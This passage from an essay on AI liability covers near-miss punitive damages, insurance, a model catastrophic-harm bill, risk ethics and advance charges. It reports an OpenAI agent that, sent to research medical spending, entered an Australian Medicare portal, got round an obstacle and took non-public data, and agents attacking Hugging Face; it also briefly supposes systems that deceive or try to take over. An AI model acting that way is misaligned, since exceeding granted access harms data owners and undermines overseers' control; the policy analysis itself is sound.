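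If near misses are fairly common, the repair works well. At a 10% chance of a near miss, the company would bear the full expected harm, although it could never pay for the catastrophes. It would also have a strong reason to prevent them. If the jury took precautions into account, one that halved the chance of the $100tn accident would reduce the award to $139bn, saving the company an average of $9.9bn a year.

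If near misses are rare, the judgment-proof problem returns. With a 1% chance of a near miss, the same precaution would reduce the award needed from $2.4tn to $1.4tn. Either sum would bankrupt the company, so the precaution would save it nothing in near-miss damages. The break-even point is a near-miss chance of about 2.4% a year.

Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, worried that a very capable AI system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that some systems would try to take over and fail, and others would pursue narrow goals without caring whether they were caught later. He also thinks courts need only a few near misses, and in principle none, because developers will respond to the expectation of damages. But Weil concedes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that his approach wouldn't work for uninsurable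 risks that are unlikely to produce a near miss first.

Developers could also make near misses rarer without making catastrophes less likely. The company in the clinical trial could bar its system from contacting patients, which would prevent that lawsuit but leave the system just as prone to deceive. Weil accepts that this could happen and proposes awarding the highest punitive damages for the kinds of small harm that developers can best prevent by also reducing the large risk. That would help, but a court would then have to estimate both the size of the large risk and how closely the small one is connected to it.

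### What a court could award

American law would currently block most of these awards. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and a developer that tested its system carefully and was wrong has acted with neither. The constitutional right to due process also limits their size. In 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that they should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. Weil's are 200 times, and at nine times the participants in the clinical trial would share $90m instead of $2bn.

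Weil thinks the malice requirement makes little sense if punitive damages are meant to deter harm that ordinary damages deter too weakly. State courts could drop the requirement, but he told AXRP not to expect them to. Polinsky and Shavell, two more prominent scholars, made a similar case decades ago and courts didn't follow it. Weil is more hopeful about legislation, which would also give developers advance notice and so might ease the constitutional problem.

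He also wants strict liability, because courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. If a driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger. A court would also be unlikely to ask whether a developer should have built a particular model at all.

Even if the law allowed the award, the jury would have to estimate how likely a catastrophe had been when none happened. In Weil's example, the punitive damages would be $2m if the developer's expert persuaded the jury that the chance was 0.0002%, but $20bn if the plaintiffs' expert persuaded it that the chance was 2%.

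Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly. Regulators must make theirs before anything goes wrong, whereas a jury has seen how a particular system failed. He also argues that juries can be inaccurate as long as they aren't biased, since developers care about the average award they expect.

The comparison with regulators is fair, but the point about averages fails for awards close to what the company owns. Suppose the right award is $1tn and juries are equally likely to award $0.2tn or $1.8tn. The average award is correct, but a company with $1tn would pay only $0.6tn on average, because it would pay the low award in full but only $1tn of the high one.

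Victims abroad would have the same trouble enforcing these awards as ordinary ones, and developers might move to countries with weaker liability rules. Weil again proposes a treaty on mutual enforcement. It could be even harder to persuade countries to enforce near-miss awards, because courts in some countries, including Japan, refuse to enforce foreign punitive damages.

### An AI agent in an Australian government portal

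In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was testing the agent internally and had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent obtained both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

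OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and warned of legal consequences. OpenAI has since said that its agents also entered a New South Wales government website, and has notified more than 100 organisations that its agents targeted them. In July its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

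Hanson's formula gives a wide range of damages for the Medicare breach, depending on how many of its near-miss conditions a court finds were met. The system was certainly an agent. A court might also find that it could do a wide range of tasks, that OpenAI had monitored it negligently, and that taking non-public data counted as stealing. The other four conditions, such as fighting its owners for control, don't seem to apply. Assuming the breach cost Australia $1m, with *M* and *F* as before, OpenAI would owe $33m if one condition applied and $891m if four did.

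Under Weil's approach, the breach partly resembles the clinical trial, because the agent got round an obstacle instead of reporting it. OpenAI could argue that an agent sent to find statistics would have stopped once it had them. Weil responds to that sort of argument that developers can seldom show they were confident in advance that a failure would stay small. Even so, a court would need evidence that the same tendency could plausibly have caused a catastrophe, and a visit to a statistics portal is weak evidence of that. The attack on Hugging Face, which involved many agents, might be stronger evidence.

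It is unclear whether OpenAI has paid compensation to anyone. It is spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing its records for its own investigation, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*. That is about $45m a quarter, less than half of 1% of its recent quarterly revenue. If Australia sued for ordinary damages, it could probably claim little more than the cost of investigating and repairing the portal.

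The delay also exposes a weakness in near-miss liability. Australia couldn't have sued in July because it didn't know about the breach. Companies currently decide whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. If disclosure could lead to a $2bn award, they would have a strong reason to keep quiet. Near-miss damages would therefore need a law requiring developers to report incidents, backed by inspections or penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic have told Australia's parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting, though neither currently faces near-miss damages there.

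### Making developers insure

A law could also require developers to show, before they start, that they can pay for harm. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, models a rule that lets people take up a risky activity only if their assets and insurance together reach a set amount.

Suppose someone with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1m of harm. Without insurance, the expected bill is only $1,000. If the law makes this person buy $500,000 of cover, the fair premium is $5,000, so the activity must bring a larger benefit to be worth doing.

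The effect of insurance on care depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful its customer is. If it can, it can charge careful people less. Reducing the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points would then cut the premium by $500, whereas without insurance it would save the person only $100. Shavell finds that in this case the best insurance requirement does better than the best rule requiring a minimum level of assets.

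If the insurer can't observe care, insurance makes people less careful. The premium doesn't fall when they take precautions, and paying it leaves them with less to lose. Someone with $100,000 who pays a $10,000 premium has only $90,000 left to lose. In that case, compulsory insurance can be worse than an asset requirement. Either rule can also exclude people whose activity would do more good than harm, although companies that can borrow against future profits are less likely to be excluded.

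An insurer could inspect an AI developer's security and safety tests but would find it harder to judge whether they were adequate, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. AI developers therefore fall somewhere between Shavell's two cases.

Commercial insurance is also too small to cover the largest harms. Trout puts its upper limit at about $20bn, and Weil told AXRP that policies tend to top out at around $10bn. A company with $1tn could meet a $20bn requirement from its own assets without buying insurance. Compulsory insurance would add almost nothing to what victims of the $5tn accident could collect.

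Insurance could still be useful if it gave an outsider a say in whether a system was safe enough. Weil suggests that a regulator could decide how much cover each model needs, instead of just allowing or forbidding it. A developer that couldn't persuade an insurer to sell it a policy, or investors to put up the money, couldn't release the model. This would help with developers who don't believe in the danger, because the insurer would only have to take the danger seriously enough to charge for covering it.

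Damages for near misses could give insurers a financial reason to care about catastrophic risk, if insurers had to pay them. No insurer can cover a $1tn catastrophe, but the market can cover a $2bn award. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024), a report with co-authors from a Japanese insurance group, suggests that insurers may have to cover liability for near misses. Lawmakers would first have to permit this in the American states that forbid insurance against punitive damages.

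### When insurers act as regulators

Insurers have sometimes made their customers much safer. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers the country's reactors, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and bases premiums partly on what it finds. In one American study that Trout cites, drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. But he also cites strong evidence that car insurance can make drivers less careful, and cases in which cyber insurers helped customers by hiring lawyers to bury damaging information.

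Trout's explanation is that insurers want to reduce claims, and preventing harm is only one way to do it. He thinks they are most likely to prevent harm under these conditions:

- Liability is clear and strict, so lawyers have less room to argue it away.
- The policies are large and cover only a few major developers, so that each one justifies close inspection.
- Insurers can't exclude catastrophic risks.
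- A specialised insurer provides the cover, ideally a mutual.
- Developers can't use a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent company.

A law that required many AI companies to buy about $100m of general cover would meet almost none of these conditions. Insurers would compete for customers, exclude catastrophes if they could, and learn what the risks were only after claims came in. The largest companies would insure themselves through their captive insurers.

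Studies of pollution insurance support Trout's emphasis on large risks. Insurance seems to have little benefit for small, frequent spills, or even to increase pollution, but it seems to reduce the harm from disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks. But insurers have a poor record with unforeseen dangers, and were surprised by both the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the business closures during the Covid-19 pandemic. AI could well produce another such surprise, though Trout doubts that markets or governments would foresee it any better.

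### A bill for catastrophic harm

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a model liability bill in July 2026. Under its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), developers of the most powerful general-purpose models would be strictly liable if their models caused catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1bn of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months.

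Victims wouldn't have to prove that the model was defective, and could claim the whole sum from any of the frontier developers responsible. A developer that released a model's weights, the numbers that let others run and modify it, would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm from later versions. It couldn't use contracts to shift its liability to smaller companies that built products on its model.

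The bill strengthens liability where it already has the best chance of working, in accidents a developer can pay for. Its rules would make it much easier to win a claim after the $10bn accident in the running example, and a large developer could pay that claim. The $5tn accident would still bankrupt the developer. The institute's summary mentions neither compulsory insurance nor damages for near misses, and the Medicare breach would fall far below the threshold.

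### Preventing the harm instead

All these repairs try to make a developer behave as if it would pay for a catastrophe. A government could instead tell it what to do. In the running example, the company would refuse to take the $2bn precaution against the $5tn accident, but a regulator could order it to. Society would be better off, however little the company owned and whether or not any court survived the accident.

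The failure of liability doesn't by itself show that anyone should pay in advance, because the risk can also be reduced. If a government forbids the activity altogether, nobody is exposed to the risk and there is nothing to compensate. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention already focus largely on reducing risk.

Australia has responded to the Medicare breach mainly with regulation. Computertrends reports that the government accepted every recommendation of a rapid review. AI companies would have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents immediately, and a new regulator would evaluate models independently and could impose penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

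Weil argues against relying on regulation because officials know less about AI than the companies do. Rules can make every developer adopt an established safety practice, but they do little to make developers discover better ones. Strict liability gives developers a reason to do so. Rules can also be too strict. He thinks American regulation has almost entirely stifled nuclear power, which is much safer than coal or gas.

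Shavell's 2005 model has a similar limitation. It assumes that the state can't observe how careful people are, which rules out direct safety regulation, although Shavell mentions such regulation as an alternative worth studying. If neither the state nor an insurer can tell whether a developer is being careful, ordering it to be careful won't achieve much.

But this objection is much weaker against a ban. A regulator can forbid a kind of model without knowing how to make it safe, as long as the regulator can recognise it. Weil himself writes that no set of rules could ensure safety "short of enforcing a global ban" on models above some level of capability. He objects to a ban because it would be extraordinarily difficult to enforce around the world, and because American politics probably wouldn't allow it.

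A ban also gives up the activity's benefits. In the running example, a ban would prevent $25.1bn of expected harm a year, so on those figures alone it would be worthwhile only if the activity's annual net benefits were smaller than that. Someone who thinks human extinction is far worse than a $100tn loss would require much larger benefits before allowing the activity.

Borders also limit regulation. Australia can set conditions for AI products sold to Australians, but the agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal OpenAI system that no Australian had bought. Only the United States could easily have inspected it beforehand, and American officials are accountable to American voters, not to Australians.

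Suppose the United States nevertheless imposed rules that cut the chance of every accident in the running example by 90%. Expected harm would fall from $25.1bn a year to about $2.5bn, and people everywhere would be safer whether or not they could sue. The company's assets would still cover only about 5% of the remaining harm, and much of the rest would fall on people in other countries who had no say in how much risk to accept.

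## What is owed to people for being put at risk, and could anyone pay it?

Even if good regulation made AI much safer, it could still leave people everywhere facing some danger that a company and its government had chosen for them. If no accident follows, a court would not normally find that those people had been harmed. A developer owes them compensation in advance only if being put at risk is itself grounds for a claim.

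The view that people put at risk have no claim as long as the activity does more good than harm overall ignores who gains and who loses. As the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out, adding up gains and losses draws no moral distinction between accepting a serious danger to gain some advantage and exposing someone else to it for the same purpose.

### Nozick's three options

The philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), describes a person's rights as a boundary that others may cross with permission. He asks whether they may also cross it without permission if they pay full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off than if they had not crossed it.

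Nozick thinks it would be unfair to allow every boundary crossing as long as the victim is fully compensated, because full compensation is the lowest price the victim would have accepted. If a homeowner would let a film crew use her garden for $100, and the crew would pay up to $500, they would normally agree on a price in between and share the $400 gain. A crew that walks in uninvited and pays $100 afterwards keeps the whole gain.

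The rule would also make people afraid. Someone who hears that a neighbour broke an arm and received $2,000 might think the neighbour lucky. But if a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do," he will spend the month afraid. Under such a rule, many people who were never attacked would still live in fear, and nobody would compensate them for it. Nozick adds that some injuries may be impossible to compensate, and that an injurer can't always know whether he will be able to pay.

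Forbidding every crossing without consent would go too far the other way, because a great many ordinary activities put other people at slight risk. Railways and mines endanger passers-by, and so would a compulsory game of Russian roulette with enough empty chambers. Nozick admits that theories of natural rights have trouble saying how small a chance of harm is small enough, since they hold that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. He sees three ways to treat a risky act:

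- Forbid it, and punish anyone who does it even if no harm results.
- Allow it if the person responsible compensates those who are actually harmed.
- Allow it if the person responsible pays everyone exposed to the risk, whether or not harm results.

Liability after the event follows the second rule, and compensation in advance follows the third. Nozick shows that people could turn either into the other. If everyone exposed received a payment, they could pool the money and give it to the eventual victims. If the law paid only victims, a person could sell the right to any future award to a company and spend the money while still alive. But a pool helps little when everyone is a victim, and no company would pay much for a claim that falls due only when the company itself has collapsed.

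Nozick thinks paying everyone exposed to ordinary risks would be enormously cumbersome, though fairer in principle than letting people impose those risks on one another without compensation. He also suggests that if nothing can compensate a person for dying, paying everyone who runs the risk of death might be the next best thing. This is the strongest support in his chapter for compensating people in advance for catastrophes.

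These three options are part of Nozick's larger argument that a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights. Warren (2026) contends in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* that this argument fails at every step. The options are still a useful way to divide up the problem, whether or not they justify a state.

Nozick also considers compensating people who are forbidden to impose risks on others. If the law bars someone with epilepsy from driving, he thinks the people made safer should compensate that person for the disadvantage, because driving is a normal part of life. He thinks they owe nothing to a manufacturer barred from using an unusually dangerous process, if the manufacturer has other ways to earn a living. A developer that may not train its riskiest model but may still sell safer ones looks much more like the manufacturer.

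### Is bearing a risk already a harm?

In an example from Bowen's *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’* (2022), a woman creeps into her housemate's room, plays one round of Russian roulette with the gun pointed at the sleeping housemate, and leaves when it doesn't fire. The housemate might be frightened if she found out, but has she been harmed if she never does?

In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe lists several philosophers, including Claire Finkelstein, who think that imposing a risk can itself be a harm. As Bowen presents it, Finkelstein's argument rests on people's desire not to be at risk. If someone's life goes worse when her desires are frustrated, then the sleeping housemate was harmed when she lost the safety she wanted, even though she never knew.

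Critics reply that some people don't mind being at risk. They add that the argument fails even for people who do mind, if what counts is what a fully informed person would want. Such a person would know whether the gun was going to fire, so from their point of view there would be no risk. Bowen thinks Finkelstein's side can answer both objections. On the first, a theory that ties welfare to each person's own desires should treat people differently if they want different things. On the second, a person can know every fact relevant to a choice beforehand without knowing how it will turn out.

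He still rejects her conclusion. He adopts the standard account, on which an event harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. He argues that risk alone makes someone worse off in a small range of cases at most. But he thinks everyone should agree that the woman with the gun did something morally serious, so something other than harm must explain why it was serious.

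The law is mostly consistent with Bowen's view of harm. In negligence cases, people have no right to redress merely for being exposed to danger, even if the danger was foreseeable and unreasonable, though Adar and Perry (2022), in *Negligence Without Harm*, want to change this. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, argues that if liability requires harm, then imposing a statistical risk, meaning a frequency of deaths in a population, should be neither a civil wrong nor a crime. In contrast, Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend David McCarthy's suggestion that the practice of compensation reflects a deeper rule that people are liable for the risks they impose.

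Bowen's position seems more plausible, but it doesn't defeat the case for advance payment. People whose rights are violated can have a claim even if the violation doesn't make them worse off. Under trespass law, for example, a landowner can win a case against someone who walked across a field and damaged nothing, though usually for a token sum. If exposure to risk violates a right in the same way, a developer may owe people something even in a year without accidents, though the violation alone doesn't determine how much.

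### A scheme that benefits the people exposed

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk. He thinks others may override this right if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed.

Road traffic comes fairly close to meeting this test. Drivers endanger one another, but most people also travel by road or buy goods that came by road. Charles Fried thought people would agree to a trade of this kind, in which each person may impose normal risks of death on others and accepts the same from them. Nozick objects that the trade is unfair to children who die before they can impose any risks.

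The risks of advanced AI fit such a trade badly. A farmer in Malawi who has never used a chatbot imposes no comparable danger on a developer in San Francisco. She might benefit enormously if AI helped produce a better malaria vaccine, and that would count in AI's favour on Hansson's test. But the test applies to each person separately, so shareholders' profits and cures for patients in Boston can't make up for her risk.

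A payment could leave her better off, but it is less clear whether it would make the arrangement equitable. If the developer paid her just enough to cover the risk and kept billions, it would resemble the film crew that uses the garden and keeps all the gain.

### What could the money replace?

In *Theories of compensation*, Robert Goodin (2010) writes that compensation "serves to right what would otherwise count as wrongful injuries", and he distinguishes two kinds. Means-replacing compensation gives people another way to pursue the same ends as before. Ends-displacing compensation helps them pursue different ends, leaving them as well off overall. If a factory poisons a fisherman's lake, buying him fishing rights on another lake would be means-replacing compensation, while giving him a pension would be ends-displacing.

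Neither kind of compensation can make up for some losses. *The Irreplaceability of Place*, an article about islanders who may lose their homelands to climate change, argues that a homeland has a historical, personal and sacred value that nothing else can replace, and that offering something different can add to the harm. People may feel the same about the survival of their family, their culture or humanity.

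Cash for bearing a risk of death is ends-displacing compensation, because it pays for other things, such as a holiday or a new roof, without reducing the danger. Reducing other risks to people's lives would come closer to replacing the safety they lost. If AI added a 1-in-10,000 chance of death this year, a developer could in principle cut the chance of dying from other causes by the same amount, for example through better hospitals.

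Offsetting a risk by preventing as many deaths elsewhere could be cheap. A 1-in-10,000 risk of death for each of 8.2 billion people means 820,000 expected deaths. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has estimated that the best malaria programmes prevent a death for roughly $5,000, so preventing 820,000 deaths might cost only about $4bn if those programmes could expand that far. But most of the people saved would be young children in Africa. An office worker in Osaka would face the extra danger and get nothing, so the scheme has the same fault as any method that adds up benefits without regard to who receives them.

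Reducing people's other risks can compensate them only up to a point. The average person's chance of dying from any cause in a given year is about 0.8%, so even eliminating every other cause of death wouldn't offset a 1% yearly risk of death from AI.

### Payment without consent

For a risk to the whole world, full consent would mean asking 8.2 billion people, many of them small children, and a single refusal would stop the project. Nozick accepts that payment can sometimes replace consent when asking is impossible or would cost too much, but not when the obstacle is the victim's refusal. If people have already said they don't want the risk at any price, a developer can't use the difficulty of asking them as a reason to pay them instead.

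Paying people seems to make it permissible to impose a small risk on them when getting their consent would be more trouble than the risk justifies. If the risk is a substantial chance of death, payment makes imposing it less wrong, but still wrong. Similarly, a burglar who leaves the full price of the television he takes treats the owner better than one who leaves nothing, but he still had no right to take it.

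Governments could accept the risk on their citizens' behalf, which would reduce the number of parties to about two hundred. That would be much better than no consent, but it would leave out people who opposed their government's decision or never had a vote. A poor government might also accept money that its people would have refused.

Hayenhjelm, in *A compensação como reparação moral e como justificação moral dos riscos*, distinguishes compensation that expresses regret from compensation that only makes up for a loss. She writes that, on the dominant view, money can't fully repair a wrong without an apology or punishment. An advance payment can hardly express regret, because the payer intends to keep imposing the risk.

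### Late parents in Haifa

A payment might also encourage the behaviour it is meant to compensate for. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and when they were late, a teacher had to wait with the child. The contract specified no consequence for lateness.

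For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six centres, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. The fine was less than a babysitter earned in an hour. The other four centres changed nothing. At the start of week 17 the six centres dropped the fine.

| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
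|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled and didn't fall when the fine ended. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, describe the best-known explanation, which is that the fine worked like a price and turned the teacher's extra time into something parents could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini's own model relies more on what parents learned from the fine. Before it, a parent who was often late might have feared that the centre would eventually expel the child. Parents could infer from the fine that nothing worse would happen.

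If that is right, a small payment for AI risk could reassure developers. A company that now has to worry about a ban, a criminal investigation or public fury might take an official price as a sign that these would not happen.

The study is limited evidence for this. It covered ten day-care centres and a trivial offence, and the researchers expect that a very large fine would have kept parents punctual. The design of the fine also matters. A French city that later fined late parents got the opposite result after it stressed the trouble they caused staff, raised the charge with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and kept expulsion as a last resort. The Haifa fines also went to the owners of the centres, not to the teachers who stayed late, so the experiment tested the effect of charging parents without testing compensation for the teachers.

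### The value of a statistical life

To work out how much to pay for a risk of death, economists use the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, and each would accept $100 to bear it. Together they would receive $1m, and on average one of them would die. The value of a statistical life is then $1m:

value of a statistical life = payment for the risk ÷ probability of death

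The name is misleading, because the figure only measures how people trade money against small changes in danger. Nobody in the group has agreed to die for $1m. Economists estimate the figure from surveys, spending on safety and the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. The US Department of Transportation has recently used a value of more than $13m, and values in poor countries are far lower. The $1m used below is only an illustration.

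Estimates based on wages probably understate what a developer would owe. People who take dangerous jobs are likely to be those who mind the danger least, and they can quit. Someone who never agreed to a risk from AI might want much more compensation. In surveys, people also tend to ask for more money to accept a risk than they would spend to avoid the same one. A person's wealth limits how much they can spend but not how much they can ask for.

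### The bill for the whole world

The total bill is the value of a statistical life multiplied by the probability of death and the number of people exposed. The table uses a world population of 8.2 billion and compares the bill with world output, which the International Monetary Fund projected at $123.6tn for 2026, according to Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*.

| Risk of death for everyone | Payment per person | Total payment | Share of a year's world output |
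|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 | $8.2bn | 0.007% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 | $820bn | 0.7% |
| 1% | $10,000 | $82tn | 66% |
| 10% | $100,000 | $820tn | 663% |

If the risk recurs every year, the bill would be owed every year. At the American value of a statistical life, about $13m, the bill would be $10.7tn for a 1-in-10,000 risk and more than eight times world output for a 1% risk.

Compensation in advance has a great advantage over liability, because the company has to pay only the loss multiplied by its probability, not the whole loss. In the running example, with three possible accidents and $25.1bn of expected harm each year, a developer worth $1tn could expect to pay for only about 5% of that harm after the event. Paying for all of it in advance would cost $25.1bn a year, or about $3 for each person in the world. That is more than a third of Anthropic's annual sales at its third-quarter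 rate, a heavy but conceivable expense.

Those three accidents, however, leave most of humanity alive. If the developer also had a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing everyone, it would owe another $820bn a year, about twelve times those sales. Its entire revenue would cover a yearly extinction risk of only about 1 in 120,000. So unless the risk is small, advance payment is limited by what the developer can pay, just as liability is.

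At a 1% risk, the compensation owed would be about two-thirds of the world's annual output, which no company or state could pay. If all countries contributed, people would mostly be paying themselves. Printing money wouldn't help, because there would be no more food or housing to buy with it. Everyone could be better off only if the money represented new wealth, which AI might or might not have created by the time the payment was due.

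Like damages for near misses, the bill depends on a disputed estimate of the probability. Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* argues that for non-experts, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk. A bill based only on the developer's estimate would leave that part out.

### Why the sum fails for large risks

The table multiplies every risk by the same $1m, but people's trade-offs between money and danger change as the danger grows. Someone who would accept $100 for a 1-in-10,000 chance of death might not accept $500,000 for a 50% chance.

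One reason is that money is no use to the dead. Let *w* be a person's resources, *u*(*w*) the wellbeing they bring, and *p* the probability of death. Count death as zero wellbeing, and suppose the person wants to keep average wellbeing the same. The payment *c* then has to satisfy

(1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* + *c*) = *u*(*w*)

As the risk of death *p* rises, the person is less likely to live to enjoy the money, so it has to improve their life more if they survive. But there is probably a limit to how much money can improve a life. Suppose a person already has 80% of the wellbeing that unlimited money could bring. At a 20% risk of death, even unlimited money would only bring their expected wellbeing back to 80%, so no payment could compensate them for a higher risk.

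The next table uses an invented person who has lifetime resources of $200,000 and whose wellbeing with resources *w* is *w*/(*w* + $50,000). For small risks, this person's value of a statistical life is $1m, as before.

| Risk of death | Payment at a constant $1m per life | Payment this person would need |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $100 | $100 |
| 1% | $10,000 | $10,500 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $200,000 |
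| 19% | $190,000 | $3.8m |
| 20% | $200,000 | No sum is enough |

The level of risk at which no payment would be enough depends on the assumptions, and a desperately poor person might accept more danger than this. But the required payment rises faster than the risk, so $820tn for a 10% risk is probably far too low.

Extinction raises a further problem because it would kill everyone at once. A miner may accept a dangerous job for the sake of his children, who would survive him and keep the money if he died, but extinction would leave nobody to inherit it. The value of a statistical life also counts deaths one at a time, so it leaves out whatever people would pay for their children, their language or their life's work to survive them.

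### Paying the poor less for the same danger

People with more money usually spend more to avoid a given risk and ask for more to accept it. Suppose everyone's value of a statistical life is 100 times their annual income. A person who earns $60,000 a year would then receive $600 for a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, and a person who earns $600 a year would receive $6.

A serious argument for this is that if $6 makes up for the risk in the poorer person's own eyes, both people are as well off as before. In *Compensation and redistribution* (2010), Goodin calls compensatory justice "profoundly conservative" because it normally restores the earlier situation, whereas redistribution is meant to change it. On that view, a scheme for AI risk shouldn't be expected to correct the world's inequality as well.

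But the poorer person would accept $6 largely because she is poor, and the accident would still kill her. Lower payments would also make it cheaper to endanger poor people, so a developer that could choose where its risks fell would have a reason to place them on the poor. In 1995, economists contributing to a report by the UN's climate panel valued lives in rich countries at least ten times as highly as lives in poor countries. Governments of poorer countries objected, and the summary that governments approved said there was no consensus on how to value lives across countries.

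Equal payments have drawbacks too. If everyone received $100, the person who wanted $600 would not be compensated for most of the risk. If everyone received $600, nobody in this example would be underpaid, but the total would be $4.9tn, or about 4% of world output, for a 1-in-10,000 risk. Equal payments somewhere in between seem most defensible, since underpaying the rich does much less damage than offering the poor $6, but they would not fully compensate everyone.

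### People who are not yet born

A catastrophe could also deprive future generations of their lives, and they might outnumber people alive today many times over. A developer can't pay them now or ask for their consent. It could put money in a trust for them, but the trust would pay out only if humanity survived, and then the money would go to people who had lost nothing.

Philosophers disagree about whether someone who never exists can be a victim. Perhaps extinction would be terrible because so much good would never happen, even if no particular person had a complaint. That would be a reason to prevent extinction, but compensation would be the wrong response because it needs someone to receive it.

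Other disasters would leave future people alive but worse off, for example under the permanent control of an AI system. They would have an ordinary complaint, but a trust could not be relied on to compensate them, because whoever or whatever controlled them could also take the money. The most a developer can do for them is make the disaster less likely.

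## Could charges and funds collected in advance take liability's place?

Before any accident happens, a government could charge developers for the danger they create, without having to pay everyone on Earth. It could spend the money on something else or save it for future victims.

Liability uses the same money to deter the developer and compensate the victim. Payment in advance can separate these two functions. A charge would deter a developer even if none of the proceeds went to victims, and a fund can compensate victims with money from people who had nothing to do with the accident.

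Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives a reason to separate deterrence from compensation even when everyone is solvent. The death of a child is a terrible loss, but it usually doesn't leave the parents needing more money, so they would have had no reason to insure against it. Damages high enough to make an injurer careful would therefore exceed the insurance the parents would have wanted. He proposes that the injurer compensate victims for their financial losses and pay the state a fine for the rest.

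### A charge equal to expected harm

A charge equal to expected harm can avoid the judgment-proof problem. In Shavell's example, a firm with $100,000 releases pollution that has a 1% chance of causing $1m of harm. The firm could pay only a tenth of the damage afterwards, but it could pay the expected harm of $10,000 in advance. Economists call such a charge a corrective tax, or a Pigouvian tax after Arthur Pigou.

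With such a charge, the company minimises the cost of care plus the full expected harm, which is the sum society wants to minimise. The company's assets no longer matter, as long as it can afford the charge. It also doesn't matter whether any court would survive the accident, because the company has already paid.

In the running example, the company would pay a charge of $25.1bn a year. The $2bn precaution that halves the chance of the $5tn accident would cut that charge by $2.5bn, so the company would take it. Under strict liability, the company refused the precaution because it would have cut expected damages by only $0.5bn.

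A charge rewards a company for taking precautions only if those precautions lower the charge. Trout points out that American nuclear operators used to pay the government an indemnity fee based on each plant's maximum power output. Making a plant of a given size safer did not lower the fee.

### Pricing dangerous pathogen research

In 2012 researchers reported that they had made strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. Supporters said the work would help with surveillance and vaccines. Critics feared that a laboratory accident, or a terrorist who read the results, could start a pandemic. The US government paused its funding for such experiments and commissioned a study from the consultants Gryphon Scientific. They quantified the risk of accidents but could describe the benefits only qualitatively.

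*Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) proposes estimating only the risk, converting it into money and adding that sum to the cost of the grant. Funders would then compare uncertain scientific benefits with a known price, as they already do.

Suppose two experiments each cost $1m and look equally promising, but one carries a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic that would cause $10tn of damage. A charge equal to the expected damage would be $10m, raising the cost of the dangerous experiment to $11m. A funder could still choose it, but would have to expect much more from it than from the safer one.

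Insurers could set the price if the law made laboratories liable and required them to buy cover. Insurers would lose money if they set it too low. But a pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people and bankrupt the largest reinsurers, so lawmakers would probably have to cap the liability.

Alternatively, a state body could assess the risk and collect the charge itself. Politicians and scientists might put pressure on it, and it would have no profit motive to resist them. Its great advantage is that it could charge laboratories for the risk that someone deliberately misuses their research. If a terrorist used a published paper to make a virus, a court might never link the virus to the paper, but the laboratory would already have paid for that risk.

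Farquhar and colleagues want governments to raise research budgets to cover the cost of the charge. Publicly funded laboratories would then pay it partly with the government's own money, but they would still have a reason to choose safer experiments, which would be cheaper than dangerous ones. A private AI developer would get no such funding and would have to pay the charge itself.

They also worry that laboratories would hide accidents if reporting them raised the price. They suggest leaving recent accidents out of the risk estimate, or forbidding insurers to raise premiums because of them, but either rule would discard some of the best evidence about risk. Research could also move to countries without a charge. Leading journals might prevent this by requiring proof of insurance before publishing certain papers, but an AI company can sell a model without publishing anything.

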